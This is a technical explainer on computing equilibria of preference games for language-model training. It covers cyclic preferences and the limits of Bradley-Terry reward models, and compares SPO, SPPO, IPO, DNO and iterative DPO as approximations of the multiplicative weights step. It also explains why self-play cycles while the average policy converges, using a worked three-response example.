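# Computing equilibria of preference games with language models: convergence, cycling and approximate guarantees

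## What is a preference game, and what does its equilibrium promise?

In a preference game, two language models respond to the same prompt, and the model whose response a judge prefers wins the round. Several methods for training language models on human preferences aim to find the equilibrium of this game, which is a model that no rival beats more than half the time. The mathematics comes from older work in voting theory and was adopted in language-model training in 2023 as an alternative to giving every response a score.

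A model that has only been pretrained to continue text does not reliably answer questions well, so developers train it further on human judgments. Halpern, Micha and colleagues observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that people are far better at recognising a good answer than at explaining what makes it good. Most of the human judgments are therefore comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to a prompt and marks the better one. The developer then has to turn many such comparisons into a training target.

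### One score per response

The usual recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns the comparisons into scores. A separate network, the reward model, gives each response y a number r(y), and training pushes the language model toward responses with high numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the numbers to the comparisons:

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

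Here P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that the judge prefers y to y′. If the two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Chess ratings use the same formula.

Suppose the judge usually prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. Bradley-Terry would need r(b) > r(a), r(c) > r(b) and r(a) > r(c), which no three numbers satisfy. More data or a larger reward model would not help, because single scores for each response cannot represent a cycle.

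Such a cycle does not require anyone to be confused. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give a small example with three people and three colours. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob's order is green, red, blue, and Carla's is blue, green, red. Each of them is perfectly consistent, yet two out of three prefer red to blue, two out of three prefer blue to green, and two out of three prefer green to red. (How often real judgments behave like this is a separate, empirical question.)

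A person with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle: red over blue, blue over green, and green over red. So in a population of such people, the probabilities of the three preferences add up to at most 2, which limits how strong the cycle can be. Ana, Bob and Carla reach that limit exactly. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* gives the general condition, a sum between 1 and 2, and *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* extends it to a language model that draws a consistent ranking at random each time it chooses. A judge whose sum exceeds 2 cannot be choosing this way.

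### The game and its equilibrium

The game-theoretic approach uses the comparisons directly. In the simplest case, there is one prompt and a short list of possible responses. A model is then a probability distribution over the list, called a policy and written π. The judge may be a person drawn at random from some population, a trained preference model, or a language model instructed to choose. The preference function P(y ≻ y′) gives the probability that the judge prefers y to y′, and the only requirement is that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1. The win rate of π against π′ is the probability that the judge prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. With many prompts, it is the average over them.

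Subtracting one half from every P(y ≻ y′) gives the payoff matrix M. An entry is positive when the row response beats the column response more than half the time. M is the negative of its transpose, because y′ loses whatever y gains against it. The payoff of π against π′ is πᵀMπ′, which is the win rate minus one half. The game is therefore zero-sum, and it is symmetric because both players choose from the same list of responses under the same rules.

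An equilibrium of this game is a policy whose win rate is at least 50% against every other policy. Textbooks define a Nash equilibrium as a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching alone, but here both players can use the same policy, so naming one is enough. A short proof shows that such a policy always exists, even when preferences form a cycle in which every individual response loses to some other.

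Let v be the largest payoff that the row player can guarantee with a fixed policy, whatever the column player does. By John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the column player has a fixed policy that holds the row player to at most v. Because the game is zero-sum, that policy guarantees the column player −v, which is the most the column player can guarantee. Both players face the same game, so the most each can guarantee is the same. Hence v = −v, so v is zero. Some policy therefore earns at least zero against every opponent, which means its win rate never falls below 50%.

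The argument does not assume that preferences are transitive, but it does require that a policy can randomise over several responses. If there is a Condorcet winner, meaning a single response that beats every other one more than half the time, the only equilibrium is to always give that response.

A reward model can get even this easy case wrong. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red over green over blue and three rank blue over red over green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, with 60% against either rival. But red wins 7 of its 10 individual comparisons and blue only 6, because all five people prefer red to green. By a theorem that Halpern and colleagues set out, Bradley-Terry fitting with unlimited data and unrestricted scores ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the comparison data. The reward model therefore ranks red first,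 though a majority prefers blue. This example has no cycle, so the case for the preference game does not rest on cycles alone.

### Older names for the same idea

Voting theorists were the first to propose this kind of equilibrium. According to Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965 that uses only the winner of each pairwise majority vote. Peter Fishburn's 1984 version also uses the margins. Both choose the winning candidate by a lottery that no other lottery beats on average, called a maximal lottery. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig recount in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists each rediscovered the idea or a variant of it, and they show that the maximal lottery is unique in almost all cases.

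*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced the name "von Neumann winner". Its motivating case was web search, where a system shows a user a mixture of two rankings and learns only which one the user preferred. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) then made the von Neumann winner the goal of reinforcement learning when no score explains the preferences. For language models, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) proposed training a model that compares two responses directly and then searching for the equilibrium of the game that model defines. Maura-Rivero and colleagues later proved that this method and its variants approximate maximal lotteries, so the voting theorists' results carry over.

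### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Training rarely reaches an exact equilibrium, and the usual measure of how far a policy π falls short is the duality gap. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, define it as the best payoff any opponent can get against π, minus the worst payoff π can get against any opponent. In a symmetric zero-sum game these two payoffs are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds 50%, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. A policy's worst win rate is therefore 50% minus half its gap. For example, a policy with a gap of 0.1 wins 45% of the time against its strongest opponent.

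### A game with three responses

The smallest interesting case has three responses. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, use one with P(b ≻ a) = 0.9, P(c ≻ b) = 0.9 and P(a ≻ c) = 0.8. The payoff matrix, from the row's point of view, is:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| **b** | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **c** | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

The three probabilities around the cycle sum to 2.6. The sum is at most 2 for any population of consistent rankers, so no such population could produce this table. It describes a judge whose own choices form a cycle, and it serves as a test case that makes the effects easy to see.

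To find the equilibrium, we look for a policy that ties with each of the three responses, and let p_a, p_b and p_c be the probabilities it gives them. Checking single responses is enough, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against the responses in it.

- Against a: 0.4 p_b − 0.3 p_c = 0
- Against b: 0.4 p_c − 0.4 p_a = 0
- Against c: 0.3 p_a − 0.4 p_b = 0

The middle equation gives p_a = p_c, and either of the others then gives p_b = (3/4)p_a. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), or roughly 36%, 27% and 36%. No other equilibrium exists, because any other would have to tie with this one. Since this one gives all three responses positive probability, the other would have to tie with each response separately, and so satisfy the same equations.

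In a cycle of three, each response's weight is proportional to how lopsided the contest between the other two is. Response b gets the least weight because the contest between a and c is the least lopsided. The weights therefore shift smoothly when the preferences do. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with a population of three types of people in nearly equal numbers. A tiny change in the proportions moves the equilibrium only slightly, while the policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward jumps from always giving one response to always giving another.

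Compare three policies in the game above:

| Policy | Its worst opponent | Win rate against that opponent | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) | all tie | 50% | 0 |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | always c | 46.7% | 0.067 |
| Always c | always a | 20% | 0.6 |

The uniform policy's best opponent always answers c. Against this opponent, the uniform policy wins 80% of the time when it draws a, 10% when it draws b and 50% when it draws c, for an average of 46.7%. The opponent therefore wins 53.3% of the time, 3.3 points over half, and doubling that excess gives the gap of 0.067.

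Reward maximisation produces one of the two inferior policies, always answering c. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about −0.13 for a, 0 for b and 0.13 for c. A model that only maximises the score will therefore always answer c. These scores imply that c has a 57% chance of beating a, when the true chance is 20%. The other inferior policy, the uniform one, results if the developer keeps only the majority verdict for each pair and discards the percentages, as Halpern and colleagues report that many deployed systems do. All three contests then look equally one-sided, as they do in Kreweras's version of the rule. In this game, discarding the percentages lowers the worst-case win rate by 3.3 points, far less than the 30 points lost by maximising a single score.

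The equilibrium policy is guaranteed only not to lose on average. In this example it ties with a, b and c, and so with every mixture of them. The policy that always answers c wins exactly 50% of the time against the equilibrium but loses to a 80% of the time, so tying with an equilibrium policy is no evidence of being close to one. The guarantee also assumes that the rival commits to its policy without seeing the response it has to beat. A rival that could see the response first would answer a with b, b with c and c with a, and would win about 86% of the time. Both the equilibrium and its guarantee are relative to the judge and the list of responses, so if the list contains only bad answers, the equilibrium is a mixture of bad answers.

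### What changes with a language model

Standard linear programming can find the equilibrium directly from the matrix when there are three responses, or three thousand. For a language model, the possible responses are all strings up to some maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments from which models build text), there are 10^100 possible responses of just twenty tokens, and M has a row and a column for each, so it is too large to write down. Training uses only the entries for responses that the models produce, so a response that would beat the current model has no effect if it is never sampled. Much of the theory leaves out this difficulty. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most analyses treat the preference game as fixed and known, and study only how fast a procedure computes its equilibrium.

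A developer has to estimate even the win rate between two given models, because each call to the judge yields only a single win or loss. Distinguishing the uniform policy's 46.7% win rate from 50% takes about 900 comparisons, and even then the difference is only two standard errors. The duality gap is harder to estimate because it depends on the best opponent. If a developer tests a model against five rivals and none wins more than 52% of the time, the results give only an estimated lower bound on the gap, since an untested rival may do much better.

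In theory, each prompt has its own matrix and its own equilibrium, and each could be solved separately. In practice, a single network has to answer all the prompts, so an update that improves its cooking advice may also change how it writes code. The 50% win rate is an average over prompts, so a model can reach it against a rival while losing on some of them. Suppose a model wins 60% of the time on coding prompts and 40% on medical ones against some rival, with equal numbers of each. The average is 50%, but the model is not at an equilibrium of the full game, because another rival could copy the model's behaviour on coding, match the first rival's on medicine, and win 55% overall. If rivals are restricted to a certain class of networks, this argument holds only if some network in that class can behave that way.

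The existence proof also needs qualifying, because it assumed that policies can be mixed freely. Choosing between two networks by coin flip is a legitimate policy, but there may be no single network of the same size that behaves the same way. For this kind of setting, Dudík and colleagues define their winner as a probability distribution over policies. For a restricted family of networks, the minimax theorem may therefore guarantee only a distribution over many networks, not a single model that a developer could deploy.

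## How do current methods turn the game into training steps?

Most current methods imitate a single update rule, the multiplicative weights step. Starting from a policy π, the rule takes each response's win rate against π, written P(y ≻ π), and shifts probability toward the responses that win most:

π_new(y) = π(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π)) / Z

The step size η controls how far the policy moves. The normalizing constant Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

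In the three-response game of the previous section, a wins 46.7% of the time against the uniform policy, b wins 50% and c wins 53.3%. One step with η = 1 moves the uniform policy to 32.2% for a, 33.3% for b and 34.5% for c. Each response wins 50% of the time against the equilibrium policy, so a step from there multiplies every probability by the same factor, and the policy is unchanged after normalization.

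π_new is also the policy that maximizes the win rate against π minus 1/η times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from π, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Keeping π unchanged would give a win rate of 50% and a divergence of zero, so the exact step always wins at least 50% of the time against its predecessor (50.07% in the example). But in a cyclic game, a policy can keep beating its predecessor without getting any closer to the equilibrium.

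Training needs only one model, even though the game has two players. Swamy, Dann and colleagues prove this from the game's symmetry in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). If two copies of a model start identical and follow the same update rule, each faces the same opponent and receives the same win rates, so they stay identical. The developer can therefore train a single copy against itself.

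### Why a language model cannot take the step directly

The rule sets the probability of each response separately, but a network can't do this. Training can only adjust the network's weights to move its probabilities toward the rule's target, which contains two unknown quantities.

One is Z, which is a sum over every possible response. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that computing a KL-penalized optimum exactly requires knowing all the actions, which here means all strings. Z is also the average of exp(η · P(y ≻ π)) over the policy's own responses, so we can in principle estimate it from samples. But when η is large, a few of the best responses dominate that average, and a small sample will usually miss them.

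The other unknown is the win rate, which is an average over all the responses the current policy might generate. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) estimates it by sampling five responses to each prompt and comparing them with one another. A response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, so a response that is certain to beat the other four gets an estimate of 0.9. The step size η multiplies any error in the estimate, so an error of 0.1 shifts the target for the response's log-probability by 0.1η. The probability of a response that the policy never samples changes only as a side effect of training on other responses.

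### Using the win rate as a reward

Swamy and colleagues' method, SPO, hands the problem to reinforcement learning. The model generates several responses, the judge compares them, and each response's share of wins becomes its reward. With π_t for the current policy, which stays fixed during the update, the loss is:

L(π) = −(win rate of π against π_t)

The exact minimizer of this loss is the best response to π_t, not the multiplicative weights step. When π_t is uniform, the best response always answers c, which loses badly to a. The learner therefore has to take a short step and then measure the win rates again. Adding (1/η) · KL(π‖π_t) to the loss keeps the step short and makes the multiplicative weights step the exact minimizer.

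Swamy and colleagues show that the idealized version of SPO reduces to this step when the task is to answer prompts. Their practical version uses standard reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far each update moves the policy. It also needs fewer samples because it keeps a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts and rewards each new attempt by its win rate against the queue. The queue works for a simulated robot that always faces the same task, but responses to different prompts are not comparable, so a language model would have to produce at least two responses to every prompt. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on control tasks and left language models to later work.

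### Fitting the step by regression

Wu and colleagues argue that PPO takes considerable effort to run stably on large language models, and they replace it with a regression. Their method has the same full name as SPO, Self-Play Preference Optimization, but they developed it independently and abbreviate it SPPO. It starts from the logarithm of the multiplicative weights step:

log(π_new(y) / π_t(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z

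SPPO replaces the unknown log Z with η/2 and trains the network to match the result. Writing P̂ for the estimated win rate, the loss is an average over responses y drawn from π_t:

L(π) = E[ ( log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − ½) )² ]

The minimizer would be the multiplicative weights step if the win rates were exact, the network were flexible enough, and log Z were equal to η/2. Otherwise the target probabilities do not add up to 1, and the minimizer is a compromise between the targets.

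Replacing log Z with η/2 introduces very little error when η is small. A policy wins half the time against itself, so the win rates of its responses average ½. Log Z is therefore never below η/2, and for small η it exceeds η/2 by about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates. In the three-response example with η = 1, log Z is 0.5004.

When the step size η is large, whether log Z is close to η/2 depends on the preferences. Wu and colleagues consider two extremes for a large sample of responses. If every comparison is settled by a coin flip, each response wins about half its comparisons and log Z approaches η/2. If the responses have a strict ranking, log Z is log((e^η − 1)/η), which is 0.54η at η = 1 but almost η when η is large. Their runs used η = 1000, where a strict ranking gives a log Z of about 993 instead of the 500 that SPPO assumes. An exact step of that size would concentrate nearly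 all the probability on the very best responses, so even a response with a 90% win rate would become less likely. SPPO's loss instead raises the probability of every response that wins more than half the time.

These targets are often out of reach. For a response that wins 90% of the time, the target is to multiply its probability by e^400, which is possible only if that probability started below about 10^−174. Wu and colleagues trained for one pass over about 20,000 prompts in each round, so the network need not come close to these targets. Far from the target, the gradient of the squared loss is roughly proportional to P̂ − ½ times the gradient of log π(y). That is a policy gradient, the basic reinforcement learning update, which makes responses more likely in proportion to how far their reward exceeds a baseline. Wu and colleagues also make this connection. They describe the constant as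 a baseline that need not be exact, and SPPO as a "semi-online" policy gradient method because it draws new samples only at the start of each round.

The nominal η is therefore a poor guide to the size of the steps that training takes, which matters for the theory. Wu and colleagues prove that the average of a run's policies approaches the equilibrium if η shrinks as the number of rounds grows. At η = 1000, the inequality behind their theorem gives a lower bound of at most 0.05% on that average policy's win rate, however many rounds there are.

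### Comparing two responses so that the constant cancels

Log Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when we subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another:

log(π_new(y) / π_t(y)) − log(π_new(y′) / π_t(y′)) = η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t))

Identity preference optimization (IPO) exploits this without estimating any win rates. It draws two responses from π_t, asks the judge for one verdict, and labels the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻. The loss is:

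L(π) = E[ ( log(π(y⁺) / π(y⁻)) − log(π_t(y⁺) / π_t(y⁻)) − η/2 )² ]

Every winner gets the same target lead, η/2, whether it won narrowly or easily. If the judge prefers y to y′ with probability p, the target for y's lead over y′ is η/2 with probability p and −η/2 otherwise, which averages to η(p − ½). Averaging over the opponents y′ that π_t might produce replaces p with y's win rate against π_t. The exact minimizer is therefore the multiplicative weights step, as Liu and colleagues point out. A single verdict per pair is enough because the noise averages out.

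Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, study a variant called online IPO. It measures changes from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the starting model, and draws fresh pairs from the current policy π throughout training:

L(π) = E[ ( log(π(y⁺) / π(y⁻)) − log(π_ref(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁻)) − 1/(2β) )² ]

Here β is the weight of a KL penalty that pulls the policy toward π_ref. If the pairs came from a fixed policy μ, the exact minimizer would be proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ)/β), which is a multiplicative weights step from π_ref with η = 1/β and μ as the opponent. In online IPO, the opponent changes along with the policy, so training can converge only to a policy π for which π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/β). That policy is the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty added, which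 generally differs from the equilibrium of the original game.

Calandriello and colleagues also prove that, throughout training, online IPO has the same expected gradient, up to a constant factor, as the simplest form of self-play, in which a model plays a frozen copy of itself and follows the policy gradient of its win rate minus the KL penalty. To see why, let h be the lead of y over y′ in the loss above, that is, the log-ratio of y to y′ under π minus the same log-ratio under π_ref. Averaged over the judge's verdict, the squared error is h² − (2p − 1)h/β plus a constant. The h² term supplies the gradient of the KL penalty, and the other term supplies the gradient of the win rate. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the gradient of log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own samples, and the leftover cross terms vanish.

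The equivalence holds only for samples from the current model, because the last step of that argument fails for samples from an older version. Even then, the two methods' gradients match only on average. Each online IPO update adjusts the probabilities of both responses, which under certain conditions makes its gradient estimates less noisy than those of plain self-play.

A policy gradient step also differs from a multiplicative weights step. Suppose each response had its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The multiplicative weights step would add η times the win rate to each score, however rare the response. A plain policy gradient also multiplies each change by the response's current probability, so the probability of a rare but excellent response grows very slowly. Natural policy gradients rescale the update to remove this effect, and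 Swamy and colleagues note that they match the multiplicative weights step exactly for some ways of representing a policy.

### Direct Nash Optimization in theory and in practice

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Corby Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, also compares responses in pairs. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented it and describe where the practical algorithm departs from the theory. The theoretical version turns both sides of the pairwise equation into probabilities with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)):

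- target: q = σ( P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t) )
- prediction: s = σ( (1/η) · [log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − log(π(y′) / π_t(y′))] )

The loss is the cross-entropy, −E[q log s + (1 − q) log(1 − s)], which is smallest when the prediction equals the target for every pair. The exact minimizer is again the multiplicative weights step, provided the network can represent it and the data cover all responses.

The target q depends on how well y and y′ each do against the current policy, so it can differ from the probability that the judge prefers y to y′. In the three-response game, c does slightly better than a against the uniform policy, so q for c over a is 51.7%, although the judge prefers a to c 80% of the time. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, q always stays between 27% and 73%.

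The practical version does not compute win rates. For each prompt it collects several responses from the current model and one from a stronger teacher model, and an annotator (itself a language model) scores them all. It keeps only pairs whose scores differ by a wide margin, mixes in some pairs from earlier rounds, and treats the higher-scoring response as the certain winner. The cross-entropy then becomes the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

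L(π) = −E[ log σ( β · [log(π(y⁺) / π_t(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_t(y⁻))] ) ]

The justification is that a wide margin, after some rescaling, should bring q close to 1, but without rescaling the theory never allows a target above 73%. The scores also depart from the theory. If the annotator scores each response on its own merits, the scores do not depend on the current policy, whereas in a cyclic game the best response changes with the policy. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the practical algorithm is a form of iterative DPO and does not inherit the theoretical guarantees.

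### Why iterative DPO is a different update

Iterative DPO repeats three operations: sample pairs from the current model, have the judge label them, and minimize the DPO loss with the current model as the starting point. With unlimited data, its exact minimizer is

π_new(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the Bradley-Terry score that best fits the judge's verdicts on those pairs. This has the same form as the multiplicative weights step, with a score in place of the win rate. The two even rank the responses in the same order, because Bradley-Terry scores follow average win rates in the data, and here the data come from π_t. They differ in how far they move the policy. A win rate cannot exceed 1, while a Bradley-Terry score has no upper limit.

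Take a prompt with only two responses, and a policy that gives each of them half the time. With η = 1/β = 1, one exact update has the following effect:

| How often the judge prefers the better response | Odds on it after a multiplicative weights step | Odds on it after a DPO update |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.49 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 99% | 1.63 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 1.65 to 1 | 999 to 1 |
| 100% | 1.65 to 1 | no limit |

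A larger β would shrink the odds in the first three rows of the DPO column, but not in the last, where one response always wins. In that case, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and it is lowest for a policy that gives only that response.

Labels can look this certain even when the judge is not. A language model rarely produces the same long response twice, so each winner in the data may have one win and no losses. Only the limits of training, such as a low learning rate or an early stop, then keep the gap finite. IPO's squared loss targets a gap of η/2 and penalizes anything beyond it. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a general framework, where the implicit reward can grow without bound in iterative DPO but is limited by a squared penalty in SPPO and in INPO, a relative of IPO that penalizes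 departure from the reference policy.

Online DPO, which samples fresh pairs throughout training, is not self-play. Calandriello and colleagues show that when there are only two possible responses, the equilibrium of the KL-penalized game is a resting point of online DPO only if the judge is indifferent between them.

DPO and IPO have another weakness when data are scarce, which Wu and colleagues give as a reason for SPPO's design. Their losses depend only on the gap between the two responses, so with one pair per prompt the loss can fall even while the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. SPPO instead gives each response its own target. In the main experiments, however, Wu and colleagues trained on only the best and worst of the five sampled responses, so their data did not follow the distribution the derivation assumes.

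The table compares the methods by the first approximation each one makes, before any error from the judge or the network. It leaves out Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, which works with the KL-penalized game. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) points out that Nash-MD also needs samples from a mixture of two policies that is intractable to compute over so many responses.

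| Method | Data | Loss | Step it imitates | First approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Samples from the current policy, compared with one another or with a queue | Minus the win rate against the current policy | Multiplicative weights | PPO or a similar algorithm replaces the exact step |
| SPPO | Five samples per prompt, of which training uses the best and the worst | Squared error for each response | Multiplicative weights | log Z = η/2 |
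| Online IPO | Fresh pairs from the current policy | Squared error for each pair | Self-play policy gradient in the KL-penalized game | A finite batch of pairs replaces the average over all pairs |
| DNO, theory | Pairs from the current policy or another source | Cross-entropy with win-rate targets | Multiplicative weights | Estimated win rates replace exact ones |
| DNO, practice | Current samples, a teacher's response and some older pairs | DPO loss on wide-margin pairs | Multiplicative weights, through the theoretical loss | A wide margin counts as a certain win |
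| Iterative DPO | Labeled pairs from the current policy | DPO loss | KL-penalized maximization of a Bradley-Terry score | An unbounded score replaces the win rate |

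## Why does plain self-play cycle, and does averaging the models help?

When preferences are cyclic, each multiplicative weights step moves the policy around the equilibrium and slightly farther from it. The average of all the policies in a run approaches the equilibrium, but getting close can take thousands of rounds, and using the average requires keeping every model from the run.

### Each step leads away from the equilibrium

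We can track progress with KL(π*‖π), the divergence of the current policy π from an equilibrium π*. It is zero when the two are equal, and it grows without limit as the probability under π of a response approaches zero, if that response has positive probability under π*.

Write (Mπ)(y) for the win rate of response y against π, minus one half. Subtracting one half from every win rate leaves the multiplicative weights step unchanged, because normalization cancels it. The step is therefore

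log(π_new(y) / π(y)) = η(Mπ)(y) − d, where d = log Σ π(y) exp(η(Mπ)(y)).

Averaging both sides over responses drawn from π* gives the change in the divergence:

KL(π*‖π_new) − KL(π*‖π) = d − η · π*ᵀMπ

Suppose π* gives every response positive probability. No response beats π*, and the responses' payoffs against π*, weighted by their probabilities under π*, must average to zero, so every response ties with π*. Every mixture of responses, including π, therefore ties with it too. This makes the term π*ᵀMπ zero, so the divergence changes by exactly d.

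Jensen's inequality shows that d is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Here the average of the logarithms is η times the payoff of π against itself, which is zero. The two quantities are equal only if every response ties with π, in which case π is already an equilibrium. From any other starting point, the step increases the divergence.

Here is one step in the three-response game, starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with η = 1:

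| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Win rate against the current policy, minus ½ | −0.11 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| Probability times exp(payoff) | 0.179 | 0.480 | 0.345 |
| New probability | 0.178 | 0.478 | 0.343 |

The third row sums to 1.0046, so d = log 1.0046 ≈ 0.0046, and the divergence from the equilibrium (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) rises from 0.122 to 0.127. The step moved b slightly toward its equilibrium value, but it also reduced a, which was already too rare.

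The new policy looks better by other measures, winning 50.9% of the time against the old one and slightly reducing the duality gap, from 0.280 to 0.276. But the gap rises and falls as the policy circles the equilibrium, so a few rounds of improvement are weak evidence of convergence.

The proof holds for every step size, so no learning-rate schedule can make this divergence fall, though smaller steps slow the drift. For small η, the drift per round, d, is about η²/2 times the variance of the responses' win rates. Halving η cuts the drift per round to a quarter, but a lap around the equilibrium takes twice as many rounds, so the drift per lap is halved. Close to the equilibrium of this game, a lap takes about 30 rounds at η = 1 and the divergence grows by a factor of 3.7. At η = 0.3, a lap takes about 100 rounds and the factor is 1.5.

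No realistic equilibrium gives every possible string positive probability, since most strings are gibberish. When an equilibrium π* leaves some responses out, it can beat the current policy π by a positive margin, π*ᵀMπ. While the policy still produces many bad responses, this margin can outweigh d, and self-play makes progress. The margin shrinks as the bad responses disappear. If the remaining responses form a cycle, d then outweighs the margin. This is one reason a few rounds of self-play can improve a model even though the procedure would not converge.

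### Orbits in continuous time, spirals in discrete time

If η shrinks toward zero while the number of rounds grows in proportion, the drift vanishes and the policy moves along a smooth path. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies this limit for a family of learning rules called follow-the-regularized-leader, which includes multiplicative weights and a form of gradient ascent. It proves that when two players use such rules in a zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

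The proof combines two facts. For multiplicative weights, the sum of the two players' divergences from the equilibrium stays constant, so the players can neither reach the equilibrium nor drift to the edge of the policy space. The motion also preserves volume when we describe each policy by the differences between its responses' accumulated payoffs, so a set of starting points cannot shrink to a single point, as it would if all the paths converged. Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that bounded motion of this kind keeps returning to where it began.

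The same proof works for a single policy playing itself, because M is the negative of its transpose and volume is therefore preserved. Self-play has to be checked separately because both players start from the same policy, and "almost every" starting point could in principle exclude all such starts.

With three responses, the paths are closed loops. The possible policies form a triangle, and those at a given divergence from π* form a closed curve around π*. The policy stays on its curve and keeps moving, because π* is the only point inside the triangle where it would stop. With many responses, the policy has more ways to move at the same divergence and may take extremely long to return.

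Switching to another learning rule from the same family does not stop the cycling. Mertikopoulos and colleagues find recurrence for every rule they consider, even when the two players use different ones. If the equilibrium gives some responses zero probability, the policy's probability on them falls toward zero, but it keeps moving among the rest. The policy converges only if the equilibrium is unique and consists of a single response, which is then a Condorcet winner.

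Because training takes steps of finite size, play spirals outward instead of looping. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that the divergence from a fully mixed equilibrium never falls and that play moves toward the boundary, where some responses have almost no probability. The result also covers decreasing step sizes and gradient descent.

In the same year, Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* independently proved that the policy drifts to the boundary when the step size is constant. While the policy stays away from both the equilibrium and the boundary, d stays above some positive minimum, so the divergence grows by at least that minimum every round. This can't continue unless the policy approaches the boundary. So for any positive threshold, in every round after some point, at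 least one response has probability below it.

Which response is rare changes over time. Cheung shows that, for small enough steps in a game with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, at least two of the probabilities repeatedly fall below any given level and then recover. The exact rule can bring back a response whose probability has fallen to one in a trillion, but training on samples usually cannot. A batch of 100,000 samples has only about a one in ten chance of containing a response with a probability of one in a million, so the response may have disappeared from the data by the time it would beat the current policy.

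Random sampling makes convergence even less likely. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), each player draws one action per round and updates on the action the opponent drew. Play then concentrates around deterministic strategies, even in games like rock-paper-scissors where the equilibrium is fully mixed.

### The same game with preference-optimization methods

Methods designed for language models behave the same way in simulations. Liu and colleagues ran several of them on the three-response game, starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with η = 0.3. Iterative IPO, SPPO and iterative DPO all cycled and moved away from the equilibrium.

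For iterative IPO this follows from the proof, because its exact minimizer is the multiplicative weights step. Liu and colleagues also drew enough samples in each round to make the sampling error small. SPPO approximates the normalizing constant, but this makes little difference at this step size, and SPPO's path looked almost the same.

Iterative DPO moved between policies that gave nearly all their probability to one response. Liu and colleagues suggest that each round settles on such a policy, the next batch of comparisons reveals a response that beats it, and the policy jumps to that response. The exact DPO update is somewhat less abrupt, at least with β = 1/η. When the policy almost always answers b, one update multiplies the odds of c against b by 9^0.3, or 1.93, because the judge prefers c to b nine times out of ten. The multiplicative weights step multiplies them by only 1.13. On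 a logarithmic scale, iterative DPO therefore moves more than five times as far around the same cycle in each round.

These simulations had only three responses, an exact judge and no neural network, so the cycling cannot be blamed on noise or on a lack of capacity. It comes from the update rule. (The rotation resembles that of GANs, and the authors' own method, COMAL, does converge on this game.)

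### Why the average still converges

If self-play follows a closed loop in continuous time, the average policy over the loop is exactly the equilibrium. Each response's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its payoff against the current policy. After a full loop, the log-probability returns to its starting value, so the payoffs along the way must average to zero. Every response therefore ties with the average policy, so no opponent can beat it.

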